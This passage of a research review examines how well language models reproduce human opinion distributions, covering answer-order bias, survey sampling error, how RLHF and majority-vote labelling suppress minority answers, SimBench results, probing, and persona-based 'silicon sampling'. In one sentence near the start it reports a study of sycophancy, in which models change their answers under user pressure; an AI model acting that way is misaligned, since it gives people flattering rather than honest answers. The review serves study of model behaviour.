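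Newer models are generally less sensitive to order and labels, with exceptions. *RBCorr* (2026) found that larger and post-trained models usually spread their choices more evenly over the labels than smaller and base models, though models still leaned toward "no" on yes-or-no questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models, including ones that reason before answering, strongly favor "yes" and others "no". *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested whether six models change their answers under pressure from a user, found mostly small order effects. The exception was GPT-5-mini, whose answers shifted by up to 23 percentage points toward the last option in a yes-or-no format, and by about 16 points toward the first option when it restated its view in its own words. None of these three studies used opinion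 polls, where the effects may be larger or smaller.

The usual remedy is to ask each question with the options in several orders and average the results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calls this the only workable method for models that researchers can access only through a company's online interface. Its review of earlier work found that telling a model the order is random does not remove the bias.

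### Percentages, single answers and free text

Asking a model for percentages usually produces higher scores than reading its answer probabilities, as the results for newer models on OpinionQA showed. Much of this advantage comes from the shape of the distribution, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that models know more about public opinion than their own answers suggest. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in three models told to answer as people from particular countries. Written percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 and answer probabilities scored 0.77 to 0.80, but the two methods were about equally good at identifying the most common answer.

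The methods differed in how evenly they spread the answers, on a scale from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (perfectly even). People's answers averaged 0.77. The written percentages were a little too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the answer probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

This may also explain why an early study got the opposite result. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, had GPT-3.5 judge whether short texts were offensive or abusive, and compared its answers with the votes of two to eight people per text. When the model wrote percentages for posts about Brexit, they were 0.36 away from the people's votes. Asking it for a yes or no ten times and counting the answers reduced the distance to 0.12 to 0.13. But the people were unanimous on 69% of these posts, and most of the improvement came from unanimous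 cases, which favor concentrated answers over the spread-out ones that do well where people are divided.

Which method is more accurate also depends on the type of model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two methods on nine tasks that involve predicting how a population behaves. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they wrote out percentages. Models specially trained on data about human behavior tended to do better when they answered as individuals. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when answering as individuals and last when writing out percentages.

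A model asked the same question repeatedly can also score low because it has difficulty randomizing its answers. Arabi and colleagues gave a small model the exact percentages to aim for on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, so it needed no knowledge of public opinion. Its answers still missed those percentages by a median excess distance of 0.26. Training the model to follow stated probabilities reduced that distance to 0.03.

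Few people use chatbots by choosing from lettered options, so some researchers prefer to let models answer in their own words. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, used both formats. It notes that multiple-choice results are easy to compare but may reflect a tendency to agree with any statement, and that free text is closer to ordinary use. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 simulation studies and found that only 11 included any free text, and 4 relied mainly on it.

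Ma and colleagues argue that fixed answer options hide minority views that the survey's designers did not expect. For example, someone who supports closing a street to cars only on school days cannot answer accurately if the only options are "support" and "oppose". The human data then omit that person's view, so a model can match the data perfectly without representing it.

Letting models answer in free text doesn't solve this on its own, because researchers usually have to sort the text back into the survey's categories to compare it with the human answers. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared this method with seven others in *Survey Response Generation*, using ten open models and 32 million simulated answers to political surveys from the United States and Germany. They varied the order of the options and whether the options had letters, then measured how consistent each simulated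 person's answers were, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The largest models scored 0.27 when the researchers used the probabilities of the first word, 0.74 when the models had to choose one option, and 0.76 when the models wrote freely and then classified their own text.

Having the model choose one option worked best overall for predicting individuals, while having it write out percentages worked best for matching groups. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using first-word probabilities, the method the original OpinionQA study used to obtain its answers.

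### Errors in the human answers

The survey result a model is compared with is also an estimate. Surveys miss people who can't or won't take part, and weighting corrects for this only if the people who answer hold similar views to people in the same group who don't. Suppose half of a group supports a policy, but supporters are twice as likely to answer the survey. Two thirds of the recorded answers will then support it. If the same thing happens at every age and education level, weighting by age and education won't change the result. A model that matched the group's real opinions would score 0.83, while one that reproduced the survey's error would score 1.0.

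Chance adds further error, especially for small groups. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of respondents. When opinion is evenly divided, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way for 100 respondents and 2 points for 2,500. Weighting usually widens the margin. A sample can also miss a rare opinion entirely. If 2% of a group holds a view, about 13% of random samples of 100 people from that group would include nobody who holds it.

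Sampling noise limits the score that even a perfect model can reach. If a model gave the true 50–50 split of a large group, its expected score would be about 0.96 against a sample of 100 people and 0.99 against a sample of 2,500. Adding more questions doesn't remove the shortfall, because sampling errors in either direction lower a perfect model's score. Less accurate models lose less, because a sampling error is about as likely to raise their score as to lower it.

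Some studies measure this limit directly. *Plausible but Not Valid* compared models with 263 people and estimated that sampling variation alone lowered its highest achievable overall score from 1 to about 0.83. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) split each society's respondents in half, compared the halves, and found that about a fifth of the apparent variation between societies came from who happened to be in the sample.

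Combining traits soon leaves too few people to measure a group's opinions precisely. If one person in ten has a certain religion and one in ten belongs to a certain age group, and the two are unrelated, a poll of 2,500 people will include about 25 who have both traits. The margin of error for that group is around 20 points. This is a practical reason for OpinionQA to use single traits, but doing so means the benchmark can't show whether a model misrepresents a combined group such as young Hindus.

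People also answer the same questions inconsistently. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses a dataset in which people answered the same 68 questions twice. Their second answers matched their first with an average accuracy of 0.82, and a language model's predictions had an accuracy of 0.76. The model's score was therefore 0.24 below the maximum of 1, but only 0.06 below people's consistency with their own answers. The model also tended to be less accurate on the questions that people answered inconsistently.

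Other errors come from where and when a survey was done. A high score on OpinionQA is not evidence that a model represents the opinions of people outside the United States. International surveys are biased too. Williams and colleagues point out that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and that Western assumptions shaped its questions.

OpinionQA's polls are also at least five years old, so a model that accurately reflected current opinion would lose points wherever people had changed their minds. Telling the model the date may not help. When Wu and Xiao gave Jev the 2017 dates of the poll on workplace abilities and asked for answers from that time, its predictions got considerably worse. The published results of old polls may also be in a model's training data. Ahnert and colleagues included Germany's 2025 election for this reason, since most of their models came out before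 the survey.

### Socially desirable answers

People sometimes give survey answers they think will make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. They may overstate their support for diversity, for instance, or understate their prejudices, so the survey records more flattering views than they privately hold.

Simulated answers can lean the same way, and more strongly. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, December 2025) compared three models with 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The researchers gave each model 5,441 invented profiles, with traits such as age, race and party drawn from the survey's figures, and asked it to answer ten questions as each person. For nine of the questions, they identified one end of the answer range as more socially desirable.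 On government help with the cost of health insurance, for example, that end was an increase in spending.

They then measured how much further the simulated answers leaned toward the desirable end than the real ones. On a question with unordered options, a gap of 0.2 means the model chose the desirable answer 20 percentage points too often. On a question with a scale, it means the model's average answer was a fifth of the scale too close to the desirable end. The average gap was 0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-70B's average is low partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. It chose the desirable answer too often on racial diversity and drug addiction, but not often enough on gay marriage.

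Chapala and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, several of which come from methods that pollsters use with people. The most successful change used more neutral language and asked what "this respondent" would think instead of "what do you think". It reduced the average size of the gap by 0.065 for the smaller Llama model and 0.050 for GPT-4.1-mini, but increased it by 0.043 for the larger Llama model. Only the result for the smaller Llama model was clear enough to suggest that it would hold for other questions. Using the third person without the other edits gave more consistent improvements for the smaller Llama model and GPT-4.1-mini.

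Surveys on sensitive topics commonly promise that nobody will judge the answers. Adding this promise made GPT-4.1-mini worse, raising its gap by 0.065. Reversing the meaning of the questions gave unstable results, and asking the model to be logical and objective didn't reliably help.

The experiment can't fully separate social desirability from political lean, because the desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions. If the respondents themselves exaggerated their support for the desirable answers, the models were even further from people's private opinions than from their survey answers. A good simulation should include that exaggeration if the goal is to predict a poll, but not if the goal is to learn what people really think. We can't distinguish these two kinds of success from a score against the poll.

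### What a score does establish

A score measures how close a model's answers were, on average, to those one sample of people gave to one set of questions, with the model answering in one format. If a model scores far below the limit set by sampling error, even when the options are reordered, its answers in that format do not match the group's recorded answers. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can get one by spreading its answers evenly across the options or by ignoring a small minority.

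Researchers who use these benchmarks can reasonably argue that comparisons between models are sometimes informative even if the individual scores are not. Every model answers the same questions and is compared with the same flawed human data, so many of the errors affect every model's score. If a survey's figure for a yes-or-no question is wrong by *e*, each model's score changes by at most *e*. A difference of more than 2*e* between two models therefore can't come from that error alone.

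Smaller differences can mislead. Take the survey that records two thirds support when the truth is one half:

| Model's share of yes answers | Score against the survey | Score against true opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The survey correctly ranks the 60% model above the 90% model, but wrongly ranks the 60% model above the 50% model, which has the right answer.

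The defense works less well for errors that differ between models. *GYROval* notes that models differ in which option labels they prefer, so using one fixed order gives some models an advantage. Refusals can also leave models with different sets of answered questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a comparison of models with European survey respondents, used only the questions that every model had answered and dropped eight. This makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining questions may be the less sensitive ones.

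Comparing a model's score with simple alternatives helps show whether a difference matters. Spreading answers evenly over the options gives the score possible without knowing anything about the group, and a small sample of real people gives the score a modest survey would achieve. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with samples of people, using the World Values Survey. On average, even very small or demographically skewed samples were closer to the population's answers than the models were.

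## How training on pooled human feedback shrinks minority answers

Many assistants put nearly all their probability on one answer even when people are divided, partly because of how developers train them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from raters' choices and the developer trains the language model to score well on it. An answer that a minority prefers can drop out at several points in this process.

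*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Suppose 30% of people prefer a reply that affirms their faith and 70% prefer a secular one.

### The text a model learns from

Before any feedback, a base model's chance of giving the religious reply depends largely on how often people wrote such things in its training text. More training helps a model learn what different groups think, but it doesn't help every group equally. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested 85 base models trained on the same collection of web text with different amounts of computing power. Each model predicted World Values Survey answers for groups defined by combinations of seven traits, including country, age and religiosity. Prediction error fell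 steadily as computing power grew by a factor of 100.

The researchers then tested 35 base models with up to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. As models got larger, accuracy rose more slowly for groups that are underrepresented in English web text. Accuracy for these groups was also only weakly related to a model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Larger models could therefore become more accurate for every group while the gap between well-represented and poorly represented groups grows.

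### The responses that raters see

Raters can only choose a religious reply if the developer shows them one. To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people and tested 21 models.

They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and prepared three responses to each. One response was balanced, and the other two sat at opposite ends of a scale of values. The analysis used two scales, one running from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales.

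The models' own replies to the same prompts varied much less. In English, almost all of them leaned toward reason and autonomy, and only 41% of people's scores fell in the range that the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned toward tradition and security in Hindi. (GPT-4o classified the replies. It was right 80% to 91% of the time on responses whose values the researchers already knew, so the figures include some error.)

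Developers usually sample several responses from a model independently and ask raters to choose among them. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four at a time, only 15% of the sets, on average across models, contained a response that leaned toward tradition, and 30% contained one that leaned toward security. A response that comes up 4% of the time would appear in about 15% of sets of four. In the other 85%, a rater who would have liked a response that leaned toward tradition has to choose among ones that don't, and that choice goes into the data as the rater's preference. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

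Prompting one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values", without naming the values, worked much better. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one to 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

They then used four common methods to try to move models toward each end of the two scales. All four worked better with the varied candidates than with independent samples. Varied candidates from a single model even beat independent samples from 21 models, so using many different models doesn't guarantee a wide range of values.

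Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by raters in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can see how people divide over the same choice. Raters explained their choice in writing 44% of the time. The dataset makes more minority preferences visible, but a developer who averages its ratings can still lose them.

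### Choosing raters and taking majority votes

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) sets out the choices that developers make at this point, including whether raters should be representative of the public, whether to preserve or average out their disagreements, and whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers. Developers differ widely on these choices and often publish no reasons for them.

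A rule for removing unusual raters can exclude careful people who disagree with the majority. If 30 of 100 raters prefer the religious reply and the developer removes 10 of those 30 as unreliable, the minority's share falls from 30% to 22%.

Majority voting shrinks the minority's share further. Suppose a developer shows each pair of replies to three randomly chosen raters and records only the winner as the label. If 30% of raters prefer the religious reply, it will win 21.6% of the time. With 11 raters per pair, that falls to 7.8%. Adding raters makes each label reflect the majority's view more reliably, but it also removes more evidence of disagreement.

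Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied this in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, using HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labeled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. Of 950 contested posts in the test set, raters split on 405 only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. Many of these splits are unlikely to come from carelessness, because raters who chose different labels often highlighted the same words as their reason.

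The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the contested ones. It agreed with a dissenting rater on another 29% of the contested posts. Training on the full split of votes instead made almost no difference. A third version, which predicted each rater's label and averaged the predictions, matched the majority on slightly fewer contested posts (55%).

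Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers have to fix the problem when they collect labels. Their accuracy measure can't fully support this conclusion, because it counts every prediction that agrees with a dissenter as an error. A model could therefore represent disagreement better without scoring higher. The clearer harm was overconfidence on posts at the border between hateful and offensive, where the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 when it was wrong, compared with 0.50 for the version that learned from individual raters. The study didn't test RLHF, so it bears only indirectly on chatbots.

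### From preferences to a reward

Reward models typically learn from pairwise choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for predicting which of two options wins. It gives each response a number, *r*, and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If 70% of raters prefer the secular reply, A, and 30% prefer the religious reply, B, the best-fitting rewards predict a 70% chance that a rater prefers A. This requires exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) to equal 0.7/0.3, so the difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

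This number doesn't reveal why the ratings came out 70–30. Three quite different populations would produce the same gap:

| Population | Share who choose A | Share who would change their answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 70% always prefer A, and 30% always prefer B | 70% | 0% |
| Everyone leans toward A and chooses it 70% of the time | 70% | 42% |
| 40% always prefer A, and 60% choose at random | 70% | 30% |

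Only the first population contains people with a settled preference for B. Developers who ask each question once can't tell that population apart from the others.

Real ratings contain a good deal of this inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect preferences people held before they were asked. One person in PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses, rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the figures don't show how much of the whole dataset is noise.

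Some apparent dissent may not reflect a real difference of opinion, and a model loses nothing by ignoring that kind. But removing inconsistent raters can also remove a point of view. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were, and dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Those raters tended to see less harm, and it is unclear whether that reflected their opinions, inattention, or both. Asking people the same question twice would help tell these apart, though Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone can answer consistently and still understand a word such as "helpful" differently from everyone else.

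### What optimization does to a 30% minority

Developers don't usually train a model to maximize reward alone, because it could drift into strange text that happens to get high scores. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over all responses, weighted by their new probabilities. The number β sets how much the penalty counts.

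With two possible replies, let *p* be the new probability of A and *p*₀ its starting probability. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to *p* to zero gives

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) + (*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β

In other words, training multiplies the starting odds of A by exp(reward gap/β). The same reasoning for any number of replies gives the general result, in which each reply's probability is proportional to

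(starting probability) × exp(*r*/β)

If the two replies start out equally likely, the odds of A after training are simply 7/3 raised to the power 1/β:

| β | Odds of A to B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 to 1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

At β = 1, the model gives each of the two replies as often as raters prefer it. At β = 0.1, with the same raters and ratings, it gives the religious reply about once in 4,800 conversations.

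The training objective is the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the divergence. If A's reward is 0.85 and B's is 0, a 70–30 mix has an average reward of 0.59 and a divergence of 0.08, while always giving A has a reward of 0.85 and a divergence of 0.69. At β = 1, the mix scores 0.51 and always giving A scores 0.15. At β = 0.1, the penalty hardly matters, and always giving A scores higher, 0.78 to 0.58.

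Training also enlarges small majorities. At β = 0.1, a 51–49 split among raters becomes 60–40 in the model's replies, a 55–45 split becomes 88–12, and a 60–40 split becomes 98–2.

The match at β = 1 depends on the two replies starting with equal probability. If the base model gave them in the right proportions, 70–30, the same training would push it to 84.5–15.5, because the majority's preference would count once in the starting model and again in the reward. If the religious reply started at 4%, it would fall to 1.8%. Even if 70% of raters wanted the religious reply, it would reach only 9% from the same 4% start. The penalty pulls the trained model toward the starting model's proportions, which may or may not favor the minority.

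The example also assumes that the reward model has no information about who is rating or asking, so it can't learn that one user would want the religious reply and another the secular one. It assumes that the reward model fits the ratings perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models generalize across many prompts and make mistakes, and developers often stop training early or combine several kinds of training. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so a developer who reports β = 0.1 won't necessarily produce a 4,784-to-1 ratio. The objective in the example counts only the average reward, but others are possible, such as ones that protect the worst-served group.

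Sorensen and colleagues pointed out that learning to predict text works against this loss of minority answers, because leaving out a common answer raises a model's average prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what people wrote). If 30% of the text contains the religious reply, a model that gives it a probability of 0.02% has an average error of 2.54, compared with 0.61 for a model with the right proportions.

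### Evidence from SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, published at ICLR 2026) tests whether post-training has this effect. It combines 20 datasets from more than 130 countries, covering opinion polls, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests. The researchers asked 45 models to predict how the people in each dataset had answered.

The score compares a model's total variation distance from the human answers with the distance an even split would have:

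score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / average distance of an even split in that dataset)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0 on average. Suppose that even-split predictions are 0.2 away from people's answers on average. On a question where people divide 70–30, a model that predicts 60–40 is 0.1 away and scores 50. A model that predicts 100–0 is 0.3 away and scores −50.

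Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than a guess that split answers evenly. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. Even the best models were very bad at predicting answers about conspiracy beliefs and manipulative personality traits, often doing worse than an even split. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harmful content makes it harder for them to simulate people who hold such views.

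The researchers compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted questions by entropy, a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and instruction tuning lowered scores on the most divided questions. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is roughly a 76–24 split, so instruction tuning would lower scores on a question that splits 70–30.

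Hu and colleagues attribute this to the same difference between learning to predict text and training on rewards. Their explanation fits the calculation above, but the comparison is indirect because they read the base models' answer probabilities and asked the instruction-tuned models to write percentages. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answer probabilities are often close to an even split, which scores well only where people are divided. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if post-training had not reduced the models' ability to represent disagreement.

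Grief-Albert and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because both versions of each model answered in free text. The post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another, measured by shared two-word sequences, even though the researchers had made those models' sampling more random to encourage variety. The researchers suggest that post-training may simply make outputs less varied, or that it may create a single assistant character that then plays every other character. Neither study can separate the effect of human feedback from the rest of post-training, and the same limitation applies to the liberal lean that Santurkar and colleagues saw in some feedback-tuned models.

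Models also did worse on SimBench when they had to predict the answers of a specific group. For five leading models, the average score fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points compared with predicting the whole population's answers to the same questions. The losses depended on how the researchers defined the group:

| Trait that defines the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
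| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the losses on typical questions are probably smaller. Like OpinionQA, SimBench uses only one trait at a time.

The leading models in the study date from early 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for percentages, its average distance from the human answers was 0.142, compared with 0.271 for an even split. That would be a score of about 48 under SimBench's formula. But all of those questions came from one poll about the economy, and SimBench's models did better on opinion polls than on most other tasks.

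### What models know but don't express

A model that rarely gives a minority answer may still contain information about who would give it. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang looked for this information with probes, small statistical models that learn to predict a group's opinion distribution from the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a prompt. The language model computes these numbers in a series of layers, and researchers can train a probe on any layer.

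Across 22 demographic groups, the probes' predictions were 52% to 66% closer to people's answers than the models' outputs were. Information about the groups' opinions appeared rapidly in the middle layers. Jahanparast and colleagues traced the gap to the last step of the computation, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible next word. They also found internal features that respond to particular groups. Changing these features moved the model's answers toward or away from those groups' opinions, so the information can influence what a model says, even if it normally has less effect than it could.

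Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, got a similar but less consistent result for voting. They trained probes to recognize the positions of political parties, used the probes to find parts of seven models associated with each party, and measured how strongly descriptions of voters activated those parts. In six national elections, the resulting forecasts were often closer to survey results than the models' answers, especially when the descriptions used traits such as age and education. The gains varied between parties, countries and models. An advantage of this method is that it trains the probes on party positions, so the training doesn't require voters' survey answers.

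A probe trained on survey results can learn what opinion distributions usually look like, for instance that people rarely all choose the same option. A probe that learned only this would beat a model that puts nearly all the probability on one answer, so the 52–66% improvement doesn't mean that models contain detailed hidden information about each group.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested more directly whether a model represents how groups differ. For 169 groups that combine two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, it compared how far apart the groups' real survey answers were with how far apart the model's internal representations were when given descriptions of the groups. In the small open model Mistral-7B, the two sets of distances had a correlation of up to 0.63 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for groups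 defined by race and religion.

Very little of this reached the model's answers. Replacing a person's whole description with a different one changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. A probe on one small component of the model came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's answers did, but it barely helped predict which groups would agree more than others on a particular question. The model represented fairly well which groups tend to think alike, and the probe could correct the overall shape of its answers, but neither reliably predicted how a group would answer a new question.

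### What this means for repair

If a model already contains the information, developers may not need to teach it again. Jahanparast and colleagues' probes did about as well as further training, with nearly 300 times less computation. A polling company could use a probe directly to get estimates for a group, as long as it has access to the model's internal computations and some real survey answers to train the probe on.

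Users of closed models can ask for percentages instead, which provides some of the same information. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the percentages again came much closer to people's answers than single answers did, on both the World Values Survey and the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll.

These methods improve estimates of what people think, but they don't change what an assistant says by default. The grieving user in Zhang and colleagues' example would still get a secular reply. Changing that requires work on the earlier steps, such as showing raters a religious reply, recording how they divided, and teaching the model when to give each kind of reply. The success of varied candidates suggests that models can often write the missing replies when asked.

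Repair will be harder where the model's information about a group is weak. Mistral-7B represented some combinations of race and religion poorly, and a better way of reading its internal state can't recover information that isn't there. Developers would need more text or survey answers from people in those groups.

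## What happens when a model is asked or trained to answer for a group

Persona prompting means describing a person or group in the prompt and asking the model to answer as them. Researchers who do this for many simulated people call the result a silicon sample. The method became popular with *Out of One, Many* (Argyle and colleagues, 2023), which wrote short first-person backstories for real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES) and had GPT-3 answer survey questions as each of them. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that the simulated answers had a correlation of more than 0.90 with the real ones. Silicon samples are cheap, and they might stand in for people who are hard to reach or spare people from reading disturbing material.

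### One simulated survey, step by step

Sun and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to simulate the 2020 presidential vote of 5,441 ANES respondents:

1. They calculated how common each value of eight traits was among the respondents. The traits were race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, and whether the person discussed politics with family and friends.
2. For each simulated person, they drew a value for every trait at random, in proportion to those shares.
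3. They put the traits into a first-person description, added the question about the vote, and limited the reply to a word or two.
4. They counted replies such as "Biden" or "the Democratic" as votes for Joe Biden, did the same for Donald Trump, and added up the 5,441 votes.

Among respondents, 58.9% chose Biden. Ten runs of the simulation gave him between 56.6% and 58.0%, and only one run differed from the respondents' result by more than chance would explain.

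Party and ideology largely predict how someone votes, so this is less impressive than it looks. The team also drew each trait separately, so the simulated sample could include unlikely combinations, such as very conservative Democrats. A simulation that used the respondents' real combinations of traits did slightly worse, giving Biden 55.6%. A close overall result is therefore weak evidence that the simulated individuals resemble real ones.

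On ten other political questions, the fit to real answers varied widely between groups. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.25 for White respondents and 0.63 for Black respondents.

Giving a model more detailed descriptions of people doesn't necessarily make its answers more realistic. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started with 1,000 simulated people per US state, with age, sex and race drawn from census data. Language models then added facts such as income and occupation, then political views and lifestyle, and finally a free-form biography. The people with no model-written details gave the most realistic election results. As the models added more detail, the simulated voters moved left, until every state voted Democratic in one simulation of the 2024 election. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 shifted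 the same way, even though the models' training data probably included those results.

### Too little disagreement, and subgroups that don't add up

A simulation can get the overall result right while misrepresenting the groups within it. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) tested for two such failures. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" in phrases like "they say".) The researchers sorted ANES respondents by sex, race, education and religion into 395 groups, such as Hispanic Catholic men with a graduate degree. They then asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer two questions as a member of each group, one about when the law should permit abortion and one about what to do with unauthorized immigrants. For each question, they calculated the probability of every option.

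The models greatly understated disagreement within groups. The table shows the share of groups in which a single answer got more than 95%:

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave more varied answers but was slightly less accurate on abortion. The figures for real people probably overstate how much they agree, because the survey had about 6,500 respondents, or 16 per group on average, and a group with only one respondent is always unanimous. The gap in variety between the models and real people is therefore probably larger than the table suggests.

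The models' answers for small groups also weren't consistent with their answers for the larger groups containing them. In a real survey they must be, because the same people are counted in both. If 40% of women without a degree and 60% of women with one hold some view, and the two groups are the same size, then 50% of women hold it. A model answers each prompt separately, so its answers can be inconsistent.

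On abortion, they didn't. When the prompt gave no traits, or only sex, race and education, GPT-4's main answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the prompt also gave a religion, its main answer across the groups became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About half of the real respondents chose the first of these answers and 23% chose the second. A researcher who asked GPT-4 about women in general would therefore get a very different picture from one who asked about many kinds of women and combined the results. (Religion was always the last trait added, so the experiment can't show whether the problem was religion itself or the number of traits.)

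The answers on immigration added up much better because the models gave nearly every group the same answer, and identical answers are consistent however they are combined. This sameness is also a failure, so researchers need to check for it and for inconsistency together.

### Why the likeliest answer becomes a stereotype

Li, Li and Qiu explain the lack of variety with a short proof. Suppose a share *p* of a group holds view A and the rest hold view B, and a model answers A with probability *q*. The chance that the model's answer matches that of a random member is

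*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

This changes with *q* at a rate of 2*p* − 1, which is positive whenever A has a majority. The best strategy is therefore to answer A every time, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. With more than two views, it is still best to always give the most common one.

A model that does this for every label will produce stereotypes. It will make each group look unanimous, and it will turn a modest difference between two groups into a complete one. It will also give subgroup answers that don't add up. Take a population with two groups of different sizes:

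| | Real share saying yes | Model that gives the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group X (40% of the population) | 90% | 100% |
| Group Y (60% of the population) | 45% | 0% |
| Everyone, asked about directly | 63% | 100% |
| Everyone, added up from the groups | 63% | 40% |

The real gap between the groups is 45 percentage points, but in the model's answers it is 100. The model also gives two different figures for the population, both wrong, even though it correctly identifies the most common answer in every group.

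The usual measure of accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. On the abortion question, a model that reproduced each group's real split of answers would match a random member of the population 44% of the time. GPT-4 matched 49% of the time, and always giving each group's most common answer would have matched 56% of the time. A researcher who chose the model with the highest accuracy would therefore pick GPT-4 over one that reproduced the real splits.

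The proof shows what a model should do if its training rewards it for matching people's answers one at a time, but not that training does this. Training a model to predict text penalizes it for leaving out common answers, as the previous section explained, so this stage should preserve variety. All four models in the experiment had also gone through post-training, which is more likely to have reduced the variety in their answers. The experiment included no base models, so its results can't separate the effects of the two stages.

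### Checking a simulation without a large survey

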